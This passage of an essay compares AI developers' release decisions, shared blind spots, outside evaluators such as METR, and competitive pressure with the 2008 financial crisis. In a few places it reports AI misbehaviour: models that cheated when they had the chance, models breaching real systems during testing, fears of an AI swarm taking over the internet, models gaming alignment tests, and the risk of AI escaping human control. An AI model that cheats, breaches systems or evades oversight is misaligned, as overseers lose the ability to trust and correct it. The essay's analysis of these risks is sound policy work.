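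Suppose the true chance of serious harm is 10 percent, and each developer's estimate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each will release if its estimate is 7 percent or lower. A single developer would wrongly release 16 percent of the time. With five developers, at least one would wrongly release 58 percent of the time, although none has become less careful. The lowest of the five estimates averages about 6.5 percent.

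Each decision to hold back is therefore as informative as a decision to release. Suppose all five developers have finished models, and each releases only if its own safety signal, which is right 70 percent of the time, is favourable. If one releases and four do not, someone who started from even odds should put the chance of safety at only 7 percent. A developer that noticed only the release would put it at 70 percent.

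Restraint is much harder to see than a release. A developer that has not released a model may have decided not to release it or may not have finished it. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's delay of Astra were unusual because both companies announced them, as PIMCO had announced its withdrawal from new CDOs.

A developer may also release first because it is ahead technically. In that case, its rivals have not yet faced the same decision, so the fact that they haven't released a similar model is not evidence of danger. The Mythos episode does not fit the simple picture either, since Anthropic initially restricted the model. The argument is strongest when several developers have reached about the same capability and most of them are visibly waiting to release.

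### Different models with the same blind spots

Banks before 2008 often held pieces of the same mortgage pools and relied on the same rating models. AI models are less alike because each developer trains its own. Even models from one company can behave very differently, as Sol and Astra did when they had the chance to cheat. If a rival's model has followed its instructions reliably for a year, that is weak evidence that a developer's own model will.

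The rival's experience is more relevant to the parts of the risk that do not depend on the model. For example, if criminals make little use of one good hacking model, they may be slow to use another. But a developer can rely on the rival's record only if the developer's own safeguards are about as strong. Fable 5's safeguards diverted some requests, so its record after June is not evidence about the same model without them.

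AI developers do share methods, and a shared method can fail at every developer at once. They filter and monitor requests in similar ways, use some of the same tests and read one another's safety frameworks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They judged that methods for anticipating misuse were still immature, and that most organizations did not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. If all the developers overlook the same kind of misuse, five favourable assessments may provide little more evidence of safety than one.

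The first developer to release stands out less when developers' estimates share an error. If three quarters of the variation in the estimates comes from the shared error, the most optimistic of five is only 0.58 standard deviations above the group's average. But when the shared error is large, the cautious developers are badly wrong too, and comparing estimates will not reveal the error.

Events in summer 2026 showed that OpenAI and Anthropic shared a weakness, since both had run tests in which a model could reach systems it was not supposed to touch. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing, Axios reported. So neither company's confidence in its own testing was good evidence that the other's testing was secure.

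The episode is also the clearest case of AI developers learning from one another. It gave Anthropic a reason for caution, as a competitor's write-down had given Citigroup one in 2007. A rival's accident shows that something can go wrong, so it is often more informative than a success, which may only mean that nothing has gone wrong yet.

### What use after release reveals

Once a model is in wide use, common problems appear quickly. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day with a new model, and one in 100,000 produces a visible fault. That makes 100 faults a day, so the developer and its rivals should soon hear about them. Developers can reasonably learn about harms of this kind by watching a competitor's release.

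When disasters are rare, a few months without one is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an unsafe model has a 2 percent chance of enabling a catastrophe in any year. A developer that initially puts the chance that a rival's model is safe at 50 percent should raise it to only 50.3 percent after six months without a catastrophe. Even if an unsafe model caused one every two months on average, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in six months.

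Wider use reveals more of the faults that any user might encounter, but it does not solve this problem, because a catastrophe may depend on the few people who have both the skill and the intention to cause one. Billions of ordinary conversations provide little evidence about what those people could do.

Some harms would also take a long time to appear. When OpenAI tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it examines five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release. If a group needed 18 months to complete them, the first 18 months without an attack would show almost nothing about whether the model had helped. An attacker who had used a model to break into a network might also keep the access secret until it was useful.

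A model can also become more dangerous after its release without changing, because people find better ways to use it. OpenAI therefore treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. A year without incidents is weaker evidence that the next year will be safe if users now have better software for running the model or have discovered new ways around its safeguards.

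Limited releases reduce the immediate danger, and trusted users may find problems that the developer missed. But organizations that use Mythos Preview to protect their software are a much safer group of users than the general public, so a good record among them would give a rival little evidence to justify a general release.

A developer that releases a model can see more of its risks than rivals can. It can monitor for attempted misuse and count how often its safeguards stop someone, so it may notice a growing danger before anyone is harmed. Rivals see only what the developer publishes, what outsiders discover and what the law requires it to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for the company's risk assessments. How much OpenAI can learn from those models depends on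 how much other developers disclose about attacks that nearly succeeded.

Without that evidence, a quiet period can easily make developers overconfident, as 24 good years did at Moody's. AI developers have much shorter records, and they replace their models so often that much of each record comes from models weaker than the one they are about to release.

Mortgage investors could see warning signs in the ABX index months before the panic, but no traded price measures the risk of an AI catastrophe. A developer's share price is a poor substitute, because shareholders cannot lose more than they have invested. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would cost the world $5 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe rises by 1 percentage point, the expected harm rises by $50 billion, but the company's value should fall by at most $5 billion, or 1 percent. Its shares could easily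 move that much in a day for unrelated reasons.

Some firms also have to notice their mistakes when prices move against them, as Goldman Sachs did in 2006 when it took daily losses. An AI developer that has underestimated a catastrophic risk has no such losses, and its revenue may keep growing until the harm occurs.

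## Competition, outside evaluators and rescue among AI developers

A developer that has learned nothing from a rival's release may still match it to keep its customers, staff and investors. In 2007 Charles Prince privately asked regulators to restrain every bank at once, because he thought no bank could stop alone. In 2026 senior people at the leading AI companies made a similar request in public.

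On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of these companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement. In September each published an essay that went further.

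### The September appeals

Pachocki (2026) published the essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra. Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to try to do the right thing. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their written reasoning, and Pachocki said this method was becoming less reliable.

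He hoped developers would voluntarily slow down until they had shared safety standards. He wanted these standards to become widely mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. He also asked governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Pachocki also explained why OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. He called this "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", but stressed that he did not necessarily think a great acceleration was the right collective choice. He described competitive pressure as plainly as Prince did, but he also had a reason that did not depend on market share. He thought defending against dangerous AI would require powerful, aligned AI.

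About a week later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

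- Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead, which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some of both. He did not propose to stop training models.

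Prince mainly worried that Citigroup would lose money on bad loans, whereas Amodei and Pachocki worried about harm to everyone. Falling behind may also be harder to reverse in AI. A bank that sat out a year of buyout lending would still have had its capital when it returned, but an AI developer that pauses may find that its rivals' better models are already helping to build the next ones.

A public appeal can also be good for business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. A limit on progress might preserve its lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's call, but a company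 that is behind may also welcome a limit on the leader. These executives' support for a common rule is therefore weaker evidence of their beliefs than Prince's private request was of his.

Some outsiders doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

More than a year earlier, in June 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had told a conference in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He argued that companies should develop AI in the open if they wanted it to be safe. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a slowdown could hurt its sales. Openness would help developers learn from one another's evidence, but it would not relieve the pressure on a company that already doubts its safeguards and fears losing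 customers.

### What the companies did next

On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord was voluntary and created no binding rules.

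Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also each reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, whereas Citigroup had not slowed its buyout lending. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In November Amodei proposed principles for a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable.

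Development as a whole showed little sign of slowing. When Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR finished its work at Anthropic less than two months after Amodei's essay, so its estimate cannot show whether Anthropic would otherwise have moved even faster.

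### Whether the companies could agree to slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In this situation each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. With two developers, one of them might value the outcomes like this:

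| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

Each developer gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each get if both slowed down. A promise to slow down would not hold without a penalty for breaking it.

The problem is easier to solve if the developer fears what it might build. If it thinks racing alone would be dangerous enough to reduce the 4 to 2, it will race if its rival races but slow down if its rival does. Each developer then mainly needs to know what the other is doing. Amodei and Pachocki wrote as though this were their position. Scientific American reported that Anthropic said a pause would work only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down.

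Banks making buyout loans probably faced something closer to a true prisoner's dilemma. If the others had stopped, a bank that kept lending could have demanded better terms from borrowers. AI developers could be in the same position if most of the harm from racing would fall on other people, because that harm would then barely reduce what a developer gains by racing while the others hold back.

American antitrust law might prevent AI developers from agreeing to slow down, even if they all wanted to. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and the government can prosecute serious cases as crimes. Arguing that an agreement protects safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Sharing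 test results carries less legal risk than agreeing when to train or release a model, but an agreement on timing would do more to slow a race.

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Companies allowed to slow down together could use that permission to keep prices high or newcomers out. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid this problem because the companies would not need to reach an agreement. Prince had wanted bank regulators to set a similar common limit.

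### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), tested how people behave in a simplified race. The analysis covered 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round they chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

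Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, but the setback took effect only if the player won or tied. The risk equalled the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent risk.

The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

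The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was a response to the opponent's last choice. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were 84 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. This was not an information cascade, because the same rules set the risk for both players and the opponent had no private signal about it. Players may have feared losing or wanted to retaliate.

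The paper's title claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with a lead.

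Every pair competed, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would have taken without a rival. Participants also risked only themselves, whereas an AI developer could harm many other people and might find the risk more tempting for that reason. A new experiment would have to confirm the patterns that the researchers found after their original predictions failed.

Players in the experiment were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it. Silva found no such effect among banks, which followed their competitors only towards more risk. Players could see their opponent's choice after every round, but AI developers seldom know whether a rival has slowed down. Outside evaluators could tell them, if developers and the public can trust the evaluators' reports.

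### Who pays and chooses the evaluators

Rating agencies depended on fees from the issuers that chose them, which encouraged them to match a competitor's lenient standards. AI developers choose their evaluators too. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was working with SecureBio and Accenture and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wanted evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assessed and not depend on it financially or operationally.

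According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its November assessment, although Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. S&P could have lost a fee of about $500,000 by giving a harsh verdict on a large CDO. METR had no fee to lose, but a harsh verdict could lead Anthropic to withdraw its access.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had over it. Gyges also cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

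Both objections are reasonable, but METR has not behaved like an agency eager to please. In May METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One of its criticisms was that a survey of Anthropic's staff was too small and poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. Three months later Anthropic gave METR more access, but by then the summer's incidents had made a credible outside evaluator more valuable to the company, so it may be less tolerant of criticism in quieter times.

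### What the evaluators could see

The Moody's and S&P teams that rated CDOs accepted the existing ratings of the bonds inside them. METR could examine Anthropic's evidence in much more depth. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and the use of AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR staff had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

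*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level matched the best practice of January 2026, and auditors at that level still relied heavily on what the company told them. METR's later work at Anthropic seems to approach the second level, which requires more access to private information and an assessment of the whole company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

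Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the examiners embedded at Citigroup misjudged its CDOs as badly as its managers did. Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argued that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

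### What METR concluded and what Anthropic removed

On 5 November METR published two documents on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

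Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was not false, but it made Anthropic sound more certain than it was.

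The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main index it used gave 1.9, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, but it could remove confidential information from the published text. METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

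The reason may well be genuine, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors do the same. But the secrecy leaves outsiders worse off than CDO investors were. Economists could later check CDO ratings against the agencies' published methods, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check METR's judgement in the same way.

The redactions also leave rival developers with METR's verdict but little of the private evidence behind it. Cascades start in similar conditions, when later firms can see a decision but not the reasons for it. METR reduced this danger by explaining its doubts, which a letter grade cannot do. Redactions on this scale are avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important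 to its conclusions.

### Whether developers could shop for a lenient verdict

A developer that dislikes one evaluator's approach can choose another. Brundage and colleagues found that contracts for assessments based on private information are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of the results. Arrangers of CDOs had similar freedom when they could drop a rating agency and keep its preliminary rating secret.

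Suppose an evaluator mistakenly passes an unsafe model 20 percent of the time. If a developer can secretly consult three such evaluators and publish only the best result, an unsafe model has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one pass. With five evaluators, the chance is 67 percent. These figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent, and none of the evaluators has to be dishonest. If the developer had to publish every result, outsiders could see that most evaluators had failed the model.

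Evaluators have wide scope to disagree about AI models. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that a model has learned to game them. Before the financial crisis, issuers gained most from shopping for ratings when securities were complex and honest agencies disagreed about them. AI developers could gain from shopping among evaluators in the same way.

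METR does not seem to compete for fees with a close rival, as Moody's did, though this could change as the industry grows. Brundage and colleagues want many more auditors, quickly. Without rules to prevent it, this would give developers more chances to find a lenient one. The paper proposes standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for favourable terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also proposes a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors that could revoke their accreditation.

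American capital rules gave issuers a strong reason to want high ratings before 2008, because a AAA rating was valuable to a bank even if the bank doubted it. Under the rules from 2001, a bank needed only $1.60 of capital for every $100 of AAA mortgage securities, compared with $4 for ordinary home loans.

AI evaluations have had much less legal weight. The White House accord did not require an evaluator's approval for any release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring developers to engage at least one independent evaluator, which went beyond the laws of California and New York. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of some government contracts. Such rules would encourage more developers to undergo audits, but they would also make a favourable verdict worth more money, so the protections against shopping for a lenient evaluator would need to come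 first.

METR's frankness has not yet been tested that way. In May it could criticize Anthropic's risk report without blocking a release or losing Anthropic a contract, whereas S&P's analysts knew that a strict rating could lose S&P the deal. The analysts' e-mails about lost deals became public only through an investigation after the crash, so it is not very reassuring that no similar messages from AI evaluators have become public.

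### Rescue from debt

The models of shared rescue assume that a government will save banks that fail together but might let one fail alone. AI developers could come to expect similar treatment if they borrow heavily to pay for chips and data centres.

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance the industry's data centres, then said the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI at the time, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

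That argument works when a single developer fails. If demand for AI fell short of the whole industry's expectations, several developers might be unable to repay their debts at once, with few healthy competitors left to buy their data centres. If the lenders were large banks, the government would be under pressure to step in, whatever it had said beforehand. A developer that expected this would have a reason to borrow as heavily as its rivals.

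A developer would not have the same reason to copy other developers' safety decisions, because the government would be responding to unpaid debts. A developer that had tested its models carefully could need the money as much as one that had not. Managers might not benefit from a rescue either, since it could repay lenders and leave shareholders with nothing.

Debt could still affect safety by making delays harder to afford. Suppose a developer has $5 billion left each quarter after paying its running costs, and delaying a model would reduce this to $3.5 billion. It could still pay its lenders if it owed them $1 billion a quarter, but it would be $500 million short if it owed $4 billion. The more indebted developer is under more competitive pressure to release, even if it expects no rescue.

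A government might also rescue a developer because the country's army or hospitals relied on that developer's models. Fannie Mae was in a similar position, since the US government had strong reasons to save it whether or not other firms failed. Such a developer might become careless, but it would gain no extra protection by taking the same risks as its rivals.

### Harm that money could repair, and harm that it could not

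Shareholders already have some protection from the harm that a model does to other people, because they cannot lose more than they have invested. If the damage exceeds what the developer is worth, the victims, their insurers or taxpayers bear the rest. Shareholders' losses are limited whether or not other developers are careful, so the limit encourages risk without encouraging herding.

Insurance could make a developer pay for some of the risk in advance, because an insurer can charge developers with weak safeguards more. But Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. If insurers exclude these risks, victims are likely to bear more of the loss.

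Taking the same risks as rivals might help a developer in court. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent often consider what others in its industry normally do, so a developer whose safeguards matched its rivals' would have a better defence than one whose safeguards were weaker. But this defence can fail. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats lacked working radios, although most tugboat owners did not supply them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

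No court or government could undo the worst outcomes of AI development. In 2008 governments could replace the capital that banks had lost, but no government could bring back people killed by an engineered pathogen, and it might not be able to regain control of AI systems that had escaped human control. If a catastrophe also killed a developer's managers and owners, they would gain nothing from their rivals having taken the same risk. The expectation of being rescued along with rivals therefore cannot explain why a developer would accept such a danger.

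Even a careful developer would depend on its rivals' care. If five developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, independently of one another, the total risk is about 4.9 percent a year. A developer that eliminated its own risk would bear the whole commercial cost and still face a risk of about 3.9 percent from the other four. If all five halved their risks instead, the total would fall to about 2.5 percent.

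A developer that believed these numbers would want a rule that also bound its rivals, as Amodei and Pachocki did. A bank counting on a shared rescue would instead want its rivals to keep taking the risk, because it could expect help only if enough of them failed with it.
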